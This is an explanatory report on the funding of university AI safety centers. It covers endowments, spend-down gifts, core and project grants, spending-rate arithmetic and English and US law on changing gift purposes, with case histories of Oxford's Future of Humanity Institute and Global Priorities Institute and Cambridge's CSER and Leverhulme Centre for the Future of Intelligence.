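# Endowments, named gifts and long-term funding of university AI safety centers

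## How endowments, core grants and project grants work

University AI safety centers research the dangers of artificial intelligence and ways to reduce them. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005 and closed in 2024, was among the first, and Cambridge, Berkeley and other universities have since set up their own. Most centers teach few students, so they earn little from fees and depend on donors, charitable foundations and public research funders. The terms of that funding affect how far ahead a center can plan, whom it can hire and who has a say in its work.

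The centers in this report work on at least one of four subjects. Research on AI risk covers how AI could cause large-scale harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people responsible for it intend. Governance covers laws, standards and institutions, and ethics covers the moral questions that AI raises. AI ethics and AI safety overlap only partly. An ethicist may study privacy or fairness in lending without ever working on loss of control, while an alignment researcher may do only mathematics and experiments. Both fields study questions such as accountability and human oversight. A large donation for AI ethics may therefore pay for little or no work on catastrophic risk.

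### The kinds of money

A permanent endowment is a gift that a university invests and keeps, spending only a share of its value each year. This share, called the spending rate, is often around 4 percent. The university normally owns the endowment, because a center is usually a unit of a faculty or department with no legal existence of its own and so cannot hold shares or sign contracts. The university holds the money as trustee for the purpose set out in the gift agreement, a contract that also states what rights the donor keeps.

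The University of Cambridge, for example, pools money that it holds on trust in the Cambridge University Endowment Fund, alongside money from 17 colleges and 5 associated trusts, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). A trustee body sets the investment and payout policies, and a university investment company picks the fund managers. A center with an endowment in such a pool has no say in these decisions. It receives a yearly sum, which its director or a committee spends within the terms of the gift. A permanent endowment has no end date, and if the center closes, the fund stays with the university.

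Some funds can support a center for decades, as a permanent endowment does, but the university doesn't have to keep their capital intact. One kind, which Americans call a quasi-endowment, is spare cash that a university puts into its investment pool and may withdraw later. English charities also hold "expendable endowments", whose capital the trustees may spend.

With a spend-down gift, the donor and university agree to spend the whole donation over a set number of years. Once the donor has paid, the university owns the money and holds it for the agreed purpose, as with an endowment, but it may spend the capital. The center's director usually works to a budget that the donor has seen. When the money runs out, the jobs it funded end unless someone else pays for them. It is impossible to tell from the headline figure alone which kind of gift a center has received. A £20 million donation might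 provide £2 million a year for a decade if spent down, or £800,000 a year indefinitely as an endowment.

A core grant is a fixed-term grant that pays for a center as a whole, including its director, its administrators and researchers whose topics may change. The Leverhulme Trust, for example, awarded Cambridge a core grant of £10 million over ten years for a center on the future of intelligence. The funder commonly keeps the money and pays it to the university in installments. The director has wide freedom over the research, but the center has to report to the funder and sometimes undergo a review partway through. When the grant ends, the center has to renew it, replace it, shrink or close. Any unspent money usually goes back to the funder.

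A project grant pays for one defined piece of research, usually for one to five years. The university receives the money on behalf of a named lead researcher, who decides how to spend it within the budget the funder approved and needs permission to make major changes to the plan. The contracts of the people working on the project end when it does. A center can run on project grants for a long time, but it will hold several at once with different end dates, and it may struggle to find one that pays for an administrator or for the months between grants.

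Grants bring in far more money than new endowments. The University of Cambridge reported £605.0 million in research grants and contracts and £27.9 million in new endowments in the year to July 2025. Endowments are scarcer still elsewhere in Britain. In *Endowment is the missing pillar of university finance* (2026), Gordon Cox, a former university fundraiser, puts the combined endowments of all UK universities outside Oxford and Cambridge at about £5 billion, which yields some £150 million a year, or 0.3 percent of the sector's income. Only about 10 percent of donations to UK universities go into endowment, compared with nearly 29 percent in the United States. These figures suggest that when a British center announces a large gift, the money is more likely to be for spending than for an endowment.

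A naming gift is a donation made in return for putting the donor's name on a building, center or post. The gift may be an endowment, a spend-down gift or payment for a building, and the name doesn't indicate which. The university holds the money and spends it according to the gift agreement, which also determines how long the name stays. The name can remain for many years after the money is spent.

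An endowed chair is a professorship funded wholly or partly by a permanent endowment. The price of endowing one varies between universities, and if it is low, the university may have to make up the difference. When the professor leaves, the endowment remains and the university can appoint a successor. An established post is a university job that continues after a particular grant ends. It may have no donor, and the university pays for it from its general budget. The university decides whom to appoint together with the host department, which is the faculty or department that employs a center's staff and controls its hiring and accounts. An established post protects the person in it more than the subject, because the department may ask for a specialist in something else once the holder retires.

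Universities also support centers through in-kind contributions, which are staff time, studentships or space supplied without charge to support a grant. The host department often offers these because the funder has asked for them. It decides how much to offer and can withdraw the support once the grant is over. A center with free offices and a director on the department's payroll costs more to run than its own accounts show.

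### What £10 million buys

Suppose a donor gives £10 million to a center, with all amounts adjusted for inflation. If the center spends the money evenly over ten years, it has £1 million a year, enough for perhaps ten junior researchers and their overheads. If the university instead endows the money and spends 4 percent a year, the center has £400,000 a year, enough for perhaps four. Those payouts take 25 years to add up to £10 million, but the university then still has the original £10 million. To provide £1 million a year from an endowment at the same rate, the donor would have to give £25 million.

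The comparison is slightly unfair to the spend-down gift. A university that receives all £10 million on the first day can invest whatever it has not yet spent. If that balance earned 4 percent a year above inflation, the center could spend about £1.23 million a year for ten years and finish with nothing. (A core grant that arrives in installments earns the university no such return, because the funder has the money in the meantime.)

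The choice also depends on when a donor wants the money to be spent. A donor who discounts future spending at 4 percent a year, so that £1.04 next year counts the same as £1 now, would value the endowment's first ten years of payouts at about £3.2 million and all later payouts at about £6.8 million. Someone who thinks the next decade will settle how AI turns out has a reason to prefer the spend-down gift, while wanting scholars to be studying AI in 2070 is a reason to prefer the endowment.

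All of this assumes that the endowment keeps its value, which depends on what it earns. Call the yearly return after inflation and fees *r*, and the spending rate *s*. Each year the fund grows by *r* and loses *s*, so in constant prices both the fund and its payout change by *r* − *s*. At a spending rate of 4 percent, a return of 4 percent holds the payout level. With inflation at 3 percent, the investments would have to earn about 7 percent after fees just to stand still. Small shortfalls compound, as they do for this £10 million fund:

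| Return after inflation and fees | Yearly payout after 25 years | Year in which total payouts reach £10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £513,000 | 23 |
| 4% | £400,000 | 25 |
| 2% | £241,000 | 35 |
| 0% | £144,000 | never |

At 2 percent, the center loses two-fifths of its real income within a generation, though nobody has broken the terms of the gift and the cash payout may have risen.

### Spending rates and returns in practice

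Cambridge's fund aims to return 5 percentage points more than consumer price inflation, after fees, and pays out around 4 percent of its value each year. If it meets the target, it grows about a point faster than prices, which is useful to an employer whose wage bill may also rise faster than prices. In the year to June 2025 the fund returned 5.6 percent, which the University of Cambridge put at 3.1 points below the target. That implies inflation of 3.7 percent and a real return of a little under 2 percent. The fund paid out £173 million, or 4.1 percent of its opening value of £4,228 million, so it lost about 2 percent of its purchasing power, excluding new money.

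A single year's return is weak evidence about a fund that is supposed to last for centuries. Over the five years from July 2020, the fund returned 8.2 percent a year, while British consumer prices rose by roughly 5 percent a year. The real return was therefore about 3 percent a year, one percentage point below the payout. The endowment stood at £5.5 billion by October 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Cambridge endowment launches sustainability principles for hedge funds*, but growth in its size is not a measure of return because it includes new money from donors and colleges as well as investment gains.

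Oxford similarly pools trust money from the university and many of its colleges in the Oxford Endowment Fund. A university-owned company manages the fund, which aims to return about 5 percent a year above inflation over the long term and pays out around 4 percent.

American universities spend a little more. The main survey is the *2025 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments*, by the National Association of College and University Business Officers (NACUBO) and Commonfund, an investment manager for nonprofits. It covers 657 institutions in the year to June 2025. The average institution had a policy of spending 4.7 percent but spent 4.9 percent, partly because of special withdrawals on top of the normal payout. Returns averaged 10.9 percent for the year, 7.7 percent a year over ten years and 6.6 percent a year over 25.

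The 25-year return is the one to compare with the spending rate. US consumer prices rose by about 2.5 percent a year over that period, which leaves a real return of about 4 percent. That would sustain a 4 percent payout but not quite a 4.9 percent one. Endowments of $51 million to $100 million spent 4.0 percent in 2015 and 5.0 percent in 2024, according to NACUBO and Commonfund's *2024 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments* (2025). Cambridge Associates' *Annual Review of Endowments* likewise found that spending has grown much faster than endowment values since 2022, although over the longer term most endowments earned more than enough to replace what they spent.

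Much of the recent rise comes from the way universities calculate the payout. Most take 4 or 5 percent of the endowment's average value over several years, rather than its value on a given day. In Cambridge Associates' *College and University Investment Pool Returns*, 70 percent of institutions use such an average. Suppose a £10 million endowment falls to £8 million and stays there. At 4 percent of a three-year average, the payout falls from £400,000 to £373,000, then £347,000, then £320,000. Without averaging, it would fall to £320,000 at once. Averaging gives a center time to adjust, but it also means that spending can keep rising after markets have turned. Between 2022 and 2024, spending from the typical endowment in the study rose by a cumulative 19 percent while the endowment's value fell by 4 percent.

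Returns have since been high, with a median of 15.3 percent in the year to June 2026 across 712 endowments and foundations, not all of them at universities, according to Institutional Investor's *The Performance Gap Between the Best and Worst Endowments Was ‘Astronomical’*. They ranged from 21.1 percent near the top to 3.1 percent near the bottom. Size partly explains differences in returns over longer periods, and Cox argues that small, separate funds do worse because they cannot afford specialist managers or spread their risks as well. This is a reason to leave a center's £10 million in the university's pool, even though the center gives up control over how the university invests it.

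### Changing what a gift is for

A rich university can still be short of money it can spend freely. *Harvard Endowment Soars to $68 Billion After 27 Percent Return* (Blonigen and Lee, 2026) reports that Harvard's endowment returned about 27 percent in the year to June 2026 and reached nearly $68 billion, yet the university ran a $78.7 million deficit in its unrestricted funds. Restricted funds, which a university may use only for stated purposes, could not cover the deficit. Restriction protects a center, because a vice-chancellor with a deficit cannot simply take its endowment. But the stated purpose may go out of date in a field that changes as fast as AI, and the restriction can then keep the center from spending the money on more useful work.

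In England, a gift to a university for a particular charitable purpose normally creates a trust, with the university as trustee. The university cannot use the money for something else just because its priorities have changed, and the donor cannot ordinarily take it back. The simplest way to change the purpose is under a clause in the gift agreement that allows the university to do so, perhaps after consulting the donor. Without such a clause, the university has to rely on the Charities Act 2011, which Parliament amended in 2022.

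Under that Act, a court or the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, can make a "scheme" that redirects the money under the doctrine of *cy-près*, law French for "as near as possible". The court or Commission needs grounds, such as that the original purpose can no longer be carried out, that other funding already provides for it, or that it is no longer a suitable and effective use of the money. When choosing a new purpose, it considers the spirit of the original gift, how close the new purpose is to the old one, and present social and economic conditions. The trustees of some trusts can change the purpose by resolution, with the Commission's consent. The principal regulator of Oxford and Cambridge is the Office for Students, which the Commission consults before using its powers over them.

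English law has a strong presumption that the capital of a permanent endowment will be preserved, but no guarantee. Trustees may resolve to spend the capital, without changing the endowment's purpose, if they are satisfied that this would serve the purpose more effectively. If the fund is worth more than £25,000, which would include practically every gift to a research center, they must send the resolution to the Charity Commission, which can refuse it. The 2022 amendments also allow trustees to borrow up to a quarter of an endowment's value from its capital, provided they repay it within 20 years.

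In the United States, the rules come from the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA), a model state law that the Uniform Law Commission completed in 2006. Every state except Pennsylvania has adopted a version. UPMIFA requires institutions to spend a prudent amount, based on factors such as inflation, expected returns and how long the fund has to last, but it sets no fixed rate. Some states also presume that spending more than 7 percent in a year is imprudent.

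An American university that wants to change a restriction can first ask the donor. The donor's written consent is enough as long as the money still goes to one of the university's charitable purposes. This is much easier than any route in English statute, but the donor must be willing and still alive (or, if an organization, still in existence). Otherwise, the university can ask a court to change a purpose that has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful. The state attorney general has a right to be heard. For small, old funds (in the model text, those under $25,000 and more than 20 years old), the university can make the change itself after giving the attorney general 60 days' notice.

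Grants raise fewer of these difficulties, since funder and university can usually amend the terms by letter. With an endowment, much depends on the wording that lawyers settle at the start. If a donor gives money "for research on the ethics of AI", the university can stay within the terms of the gift even if it closes the center that does the research and pays the money to a lecturer in another department. If the donor gives it for the upkeep of a named center, the university will probably need a variation clause, the Charity Commission or a court before it can do the same.

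## Oxford's grant-funded institutes, 2005 to 2025

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) never had an endowment. For 19 years it relied on grants and donations that each lasted a few years, and it left much of its largest grant unspent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005 as a three-year project to study large questions about humanity's future, including the risk of extinction. The Faculty of Philosophy hosted it.

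*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024) gives the fullest account of FHI's finances. Anders Sandberg worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, and he warns that his report "will not be unbiased, nor complete". The sums he lists are specific and match the funders' accounts. His account of the faculty needs more caution because the faculty has not published its own.

The table shows FHI's main income apart from public research grants. FHI's largest funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away money.

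| Source | Amount | Period | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | £1.3 million | 2006–2012 | Core grant with extensions |
| Oxford Martin School | £1.2 million | 2012–2014 | Grant for a program on future technology |
| Amlin, an insurer | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 | Project grant |
| Private individuals | £0.76 million | Before 2016 | Donations |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | 2017 | Core grant, mostly for reserves |
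| Open Philanthropy | Up to £13.4 million | 2018, over three years | Grants for several programs, partly conditional on hiring |

### James Martin's endowment

James Martin, an Oxford graduate who made a fortune lecturing, writing and consulting about computers, gave the university £60 million in June 2005 to set up an interdisciplinary research school. Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005) put the gift at $100 million and quoted a press officer who called it "a virtual school in a way", because the school had no real central building.

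The £60 million gift was a permanent endowment. According to The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems*, the investments would provide about £3 million a year for research. That is 5 percent of the gift. Oxford's endowment fund now pays out about 4 percent, which would be about £2.4 million a year.

In March 2009 Martin promised another $50 million if other donors would match it within a year. Thirty donors did, according to the Oxford Martin School, as the school is now called. Newman (2010) reported in *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it* that each donor gave at least $1 million and that the money would pay for 19 new research projects. The second gift therefore seems to have funded projects rather than the endowment.

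The school funded research by groups around the university, including FHI. Bostrom had heard from a colleague that Martin wanted to fund work on the future, and he made his case to the university's fundraisers. Martin took a liking to the institute and promoted it on his visits to Oxford. FHI received a grant from the school but had no claim on the endowment, so the school could spend the income on something else once the grant ended. The first grant and its extensions came to around £200,000 a year, about a fifteenth of the income the school expected. Martin died in 2013. The school's support ended in 2014 according to Sandberg, or in 2015 according to the school.

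### Research to pay the bills

Sandberg attributes 60 percent of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 to the Martin School, 20 percent to Amlin and 20 percent to private donors. The underlying amounts total roughly £4.2 million, or less than £400,000 a year.

FHI must have had other income. The European Union funded its first major project, on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. In 2015 FHI researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on risks from AI, and the European Research Council later awarded a €2 million grant for work on decisions under uncertainty. The student newspaper Cherwell reports that Elon Musk gave £1 million in 2015, which is more than Sandberg records from all private individuals before 2016. Musk had funded the Future of Life Institute's first grants, so this may be the same money counted twice.

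FHI began with three paid researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in one discipline, and FHI had none of these. Its staff applied for grants on topics that funders recognized, then tried to fit their own questions around the promised work. They also had to write papers that other academics would accept and, when hiring, satisfy the outside faculty members on the appointment panel.

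One FHI member said at the time that the institute had too little money from private philanthropists and no guarantee of future funding, so its staff had to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work in return. Private donors might then look at that work and decide not to give, prolonging the shortage.

The best example is the money from Amlin, an insurer. Insurers all relied on the same few mathematical models of catastrophes, and Amlin wanted to know whether flaws in those models could hurt the whole industry at once. By 2015, FHI researchers had produced a way of scoring that risk. Sandberg considers the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later passed it to a collaboration with another Oxford institute. The European Union's project is weaker evidence, because Bostrom and Sandberg wanted to study human enhancement anyway. FHI moved away from the subject around 2010,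 when its staff came to think that AI and global catastrophes mattered more.

Nobody has measured how much time FHI lost in this way, but by July 2007, less than two years after it opened, its staff had written 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and 5 books. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have served the grants more than the institute's aims. Lean funding did not prevent FHI's most influential work. In 2009 Bostrom began the book that became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of AI far more capable than humans, and the institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. The big grants came later, partly because of the book.

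### The Open Philanthropy grants

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave FHI a core grant of £1,620,452. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), FHI was then taking in and spending about £1 million a year. Most of its income came from academic grants, whose size and timing were hard to predict, and it had only about £327,000 in unrestricted reserves. The grant added £1 million to the reserves, bringing them to a little over a year's spending, and the rest was for new junior staff. With larger reserves, FHI could offer jobs before it knew whether grant applications had succeeded, and could promise to keep paying researchers between grants.

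The funder was concerned that more money might do less good than the funding FHI already had. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, thought a large share of FHI's most valuable work came from Bostrom. Bostrom's own research was already funded, and he gave junior researchers relatively little guidance.

A year later, Open Philanthropy offered eight times as much. Its record of the July 2018 awards, *Future of Humanity Institute*, gives a total of up to £13,428,434 over three years, while Oxford and Sandberg both say £13.3 million. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes the donation as the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, with £6 million committed up front and further funds earmarked for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy had particular uses in mind, chiefly a training program for young researchers, biosecurity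 research and FHI's work on AI governance, and it would pay part of the money only if FHI succeeded in hiring, so Sandberg's description of the funding as "generous and unrestricted" is not quite right.

If FHI had received and spent the full award on schedule, that money alone would have come to about £4.5 million a year, more than four times the institute's whole budget in early 2017. FHI grew quickly. It set up a biosecurity team, started a program that gave promising researchers two years at the institute, and funded doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff, along with interns, summer fellows and visitors. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the institute had become larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

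### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring staff and raising money. This was especially damaging under the terms of the 2018 award, because FHI needed new staff both to spend the money it already had and to unlock the rest. When Open Philanthropy last updated its figures, in January 2021, it had committed $12.25 million, or very roughly £9.5 million, of the possible £13.4 million. Sandberg says that a large part of the grant remained unspent but doesn't say how much. He blames the freeze and, before that, the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments.

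FHI occasionally negotiated permission to hire during the freeze, according to Ough. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to the institute, totaling about $20.4 million. One of them, a 2021 grant of $3.1 million for research scholars, went through the university. Another $400,000, for administration and operations, went through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that supports projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money.

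Getting money into FHI's account could be slow even when nobody objected. Staff once counted 308 emails to release a small grant that both the funder and the university had already approved, and they named this amount of work "the Oxford". Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a project to forecast the spread of the virus. A philanthropic funder offered to pay to expand the project worldwide, with part of the money going to outside software engineers. The university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept, and the expansion did not happen.

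Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up its AI governance team, which grew into the institute's largest. In 2021 the team left and became an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg writes that it did so to escape restrictions imposed by the faculty's administrators. Grant funding makes such a move easier, because a team that leaves can ask its funders to support it elsewhere. If a permanent endowment had paid for the team, the university would have kept the money.

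Others left without a new institution to go to. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the training program, resigned in August 2021. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs, left in June 2022, and the faculty sent a part-time administrator to cover a fraction of her hours. Ough reports that by then FHI had no more staff than in 2017.

The institute's senior staff asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy. They told Ough that this was badly received. They also considered appointing a chief executive to run the institute while Bostrom directed the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, and leaving the university altogether. Staff were reluctant to give up their connection to Oxford, and none of the other plans went ahead. Some suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the move to Physics,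 but Ough offers no evidence beyond their suspicion.

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish a racist email he had written in 1996, and he published it himself with an apology. The university suspended him and barred him from contacting his colleagues while it investigated. In August it told him it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the Future of Humanity Institute's remaining staff. The institute closed on April 16, 2024, and in its closing statement it blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty.

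### The faculty's side

The faculty's reasons are hard to establish. Chris Timpson, who became its chair in 2018, declined to comment to Ough. The university answered Ough's detailed questions with a short statement that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. Ough relied heavily on former FHI staff, and the magazine that published his article discloses funding from Open Philanthropy.

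Still, some of the best evidence for the faculty's side comes from those former staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote in a comment quoted by Ough that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The university criticized FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for traveling without risk assessments. Once, they bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that he delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom thinks this set the institute back by about a year.

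Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, that a good part of FHI's research was of low quality, and that Bostrom's stubbornness might suit a philosopher but not the head of an institute in such a political environment.

The university's explanation about capacity is a more plausible reason for closing FHI than a forgotten SIM card. A humanities faculty had to manage the contracts, travel and accounts of a group larger than itself, and the group's funder then offered the group several times its old budget on condition that it hire more people. Sandberg, who is critical of the faculty's administrators, also mentions their limited capacity. The trouble began well before the email came out. At a 2019 brainstorming session on what might destroy the institute, many FHI staff suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", and the ideas included a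 hiring freeze.

Limited capacity may not fully explain the closure, though. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, which already housed the Institute for Ethics in AI. Ough assumes that the university meant the lab to replace FHI. If so, the faculty had the capacity for research on the future of AI but preferred different people to do it. But a new lab might need far less administration than an institute that had once employed 40 people, so the announcement doesn't prove the official reason false.

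Nobody has suggested that FHI closed for lack of money. A longer grant would have given it more time to negotiate, but the faculty could still have prevented it from hiring, however much funding it had.

### Sandberg's lessons

Sandberg's main advice on funding is that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. Research on a neglected subject can take many years to produce results, and he thinks researchers need enough stability to keep working on it until others take an interest. FHI's experience partly supports this view. The reserves it received in 2017 dealt with a problem it had faced for a decade, but it never managed to spend much of the far larger award that followed. However, FHI never had a ten-year grant, so its history cannot show what one would have achieved.

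He also defends short contracts, though this is in slight tension with his wish for stability. FHI hired most people for two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30 percent of those it hired. Sandberg argues that FHI could take a chance on unusual candidates only if their contracts would soon run out, because it is "basically impossible" to fire anyone at the university. He believes short contracts also selected for people who loved the work over those who mainly wanted a career, but they may equally have selected for people who could afford the insecurity.

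Short contracts also left FHI vulnerable once the faculty turned against it, a problem Sandberg does not discuss. With no new hires, the institute shrank as people left or their contracts ran out, and the faculty could then close it by declining to renew the remaining contracts. Removing a group of people in established posts would have been much harder.

Sandberg writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" and made serious mistakes in its dealings with other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how they would take its messages. He recommends finding friendly insiders who can translate between the two sides. He also admits that FHI kept the informal habits of a small group for too long as it grew. He advises anyone starting a similar institute to shield researchers from the bureaucracy as far as possible without ignoring institutional politics. Ough writes that, by all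 accounts, Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty.

Sandberg is sad that FHI closed and thinks it could have achieved far more, but he is consoled that it did not outlive its purpose. He warns that organizations can lose sight of their mission and keep using resources that would do more good elsewhere. A permanent endowment makes that easier, because the center does not have to persuade a funder every few years that its work is still worth paying for.

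### The Global Priorities Institute

Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018 and studied how people can do the most good, using philosophy, economics and later psychology. AI was one of its many subjects, and its researchers wrote, for instance, about how to design AI agents that would let people shut them down and how AI might affect economic growth. In his 2025 book, Ough contrasts GPI with FHI, describing GPI as an institute that had survived the Faculty of Philosophy's bureaucracy and as "less zany" and "more academically legible". GPI published widely in peer-reviewed journals, ran 20 academic workshops and sent young economists on to leading universities. It closed in July 2025.

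GPI also relied on fixed-term grants. Open Philanthropy gave it £2,065,000 for operating costs through Effective Ventures Foundation, following an award in August 2022. Two later Open Philanthropy grants for operating costs, made through both the foundation and the university, totalled £2,395,000. Together the three grants came to nearly £4.5 million, and they followed earlier ones.

In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Eva Vivalt wrote that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to succeed the founding director, Hilary Greaves. About two years after she arrived, Vivalt announced that she was resigning for personal reasons and that the philosopher Adam Bales would be acting director. She said then that funding had become harder to get, which required some changes. But she denied that GPI had ever depended on Open Philanthropy as heavily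 as the list of grants suggested, noting that it had other funders and that some grants paid for activities years ahead. GPI had decided to run its fellowship for doctoral students less often, which she said was mainly because the fellowship took up researchers' time. She called the savings a side benefit.

Her remarks show that funding had tightened, but she was not explaining a closure and did not suggest that the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was about to run out of money. In its farewell notice, GPI said only that it closed at the end of July 2025 and that other researchers will continue parts of its work. Neither GPI nor Oxford appears to have published a reason. GPI may have run short of money, fallen out with the university, or finished the work its staff wanted to do there.

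## Cambridge's existential risk center and the ten-year Leverhulme grant, 2012 to 2026

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) started much as FHI had, with a very broad subject and little money. It studies threats to human survival, of which AI is only one. The philosopher Huw Price, the astrophysicist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, announced the center in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. The next nine months went into "turning an important idea into a reality", according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study*, a 2013 post on the effective altruism movement's online forum.

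Tallinn provided the seed money, which paid for lectures, workshops, public outreach and the staff time needed to apply for grants and find donors. It also bought out part of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's time at FHI, where he was an administrator, so that he could manage CSER as well. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* calls the donation "generous" but gives no figure. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to host the new center.

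In January 2013 CSER and FHI applied to the European Research Council for a five-year program called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The proposal passed the first two rounds, and CSER hoped to hire a full research team the following spring if it won. The main project on record from the center's early years, however, was funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which supported work led by Price on extreme risks from technologies such as AI and biotechnology from October 2015 to September 2018. This project grant was unusually broad. According to the foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, its aims included greatly expanding the community of scholars, technologists and policymakers who knew about the problem, which is close to what a core grant would pay for.

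Later gifts came from people and organizations already concerned about AI risk. By June 2022 CSER had received more than $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. Tallinn is the fund's main backer, so CSER was still partly funded by its co-founder.

The largest sum on record is $1 million from the Future of Life Institute, which published the grant in July 2023. According to the institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023), its support over the previous year had enabled CSER to fund a five-year post for the center's next director, the historian Matthew Connelly, and CSER could not have recruited a director without that support. The grant was worth about £790,000 at the exchange rate of the time, or nearly £160,000 a year for five years, which would cover a senior professor's salary, pension contributions and payroll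 taxes. But the institute gives no breakdown, and some of the money may have gone to other work.

CSER was more than ten years old and still had no permanent funding for its director. The grant also secured the post for longer than Connelly held it. By May 2026, two years before Connelly's five years were due to end, the director was Sonja Amadae, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People*.

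CSER still relies on grants and gifts. It tells potential donors in *Support us* that none of its work "would be possible without the backing of donors". Its recent grants include one from the Minderoo Foundation for a study of lethal humidity and one from the Academy of Medical Sciences for research on disease outbreaks. Neither grant is for AI research, so CSER's total income would be a poor guide to what Cambridge spends on AI safety.

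### A ten-year grant for a second center

While CSER was raising money for a few years at a time, it developed a proposal with CRASSH for a second center with ten years of funding. The Leverhulme Trust, a research and education charity funded by a Victorian soap manufacturer's fortune, had asked British universities for "bold, disruptive thinking". In December 2015 the trust awarded Cambridge £10 million to set up the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) describes CFI as a stand-alone center that would collaborate extensively with CSER.

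CFI had a broader remit on AI than CSER, which concentrated on catastrophic risk and on AI far more capable than humans. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that CFI would study these too, along with nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons. Price was to direct it, with the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. It was also to have "spokes" at three other universities, led by Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. FHI was the Oxford partner, and Bostrom said in the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) that the money would help FHI expand its research.

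Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the grant to create about ten postdoctoral jobs across these universities and elsewhere. The first priority was to hire an executive director, and most researchers would start around April 2017. Price writes in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* that CFI launched in October 2016 and soon had ten projects, most with at least one postdoc. Some projects were technical, such as aligning AI with human values and making machine learning systems interpretable. Others dealt with AI and democracy, or with the stories people tell about intelligent machines.

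Price could run projects in philosophy, computer science and literature under one award, and he invited academics elsewhere to propose more. But £1 million a year is not much for four universities to share, and neither Cambridge nor the Trust appears to have published how the partners divided it.

The £10 million was a core grant of about £1 million a year for Cambridge to spend over a decade, though people sometimes describe it as an endowment. The only endowment involved belongs to the Leverhulme Trust, which held investments of £4.3 billion at the end of 2024, according to its *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2024* (2024). About half of this was in shares of Unilever, the successor to Lord Leverhulme's soap company. Each year the Trust withdraws 3 percent of the investments' average value over five years to spend on grants. CFI received a small part of that spending and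 had no claim on the capital.

A grant fixed in pounds also loses value to inflation. British consumer prices rose by roughly 40 percent between 2016 and 2026. If the Trust paid CFI the same amount each year, the last year's money bought over a quarter less than the first year's.

Still, ten years of funding was a very long time in a field where FHI had often not known whether it could pay its researchers the following year. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the grant would help make AI safety a field where talented people could expect lasting careers, and he wrote that CFI would aim to "build longer-lasting funding on top of this".

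The grant could not provide those careers by itself. Postdoc contracts usually last two or three years, and the longest contract CFI could offer from the Leverhulme money became shorter as the grant's end approached. A three-year contract that began in autumn 2023 would have lasted until the grant ended, and anyone hired later on similar terms would have needed other funding for the final months. A ten-year grant therefore gives a center about seven years of freedom to hire, after which the director has to raise money much like the director of any other grant-funded center.

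### The rules of the Leverhulme scheme

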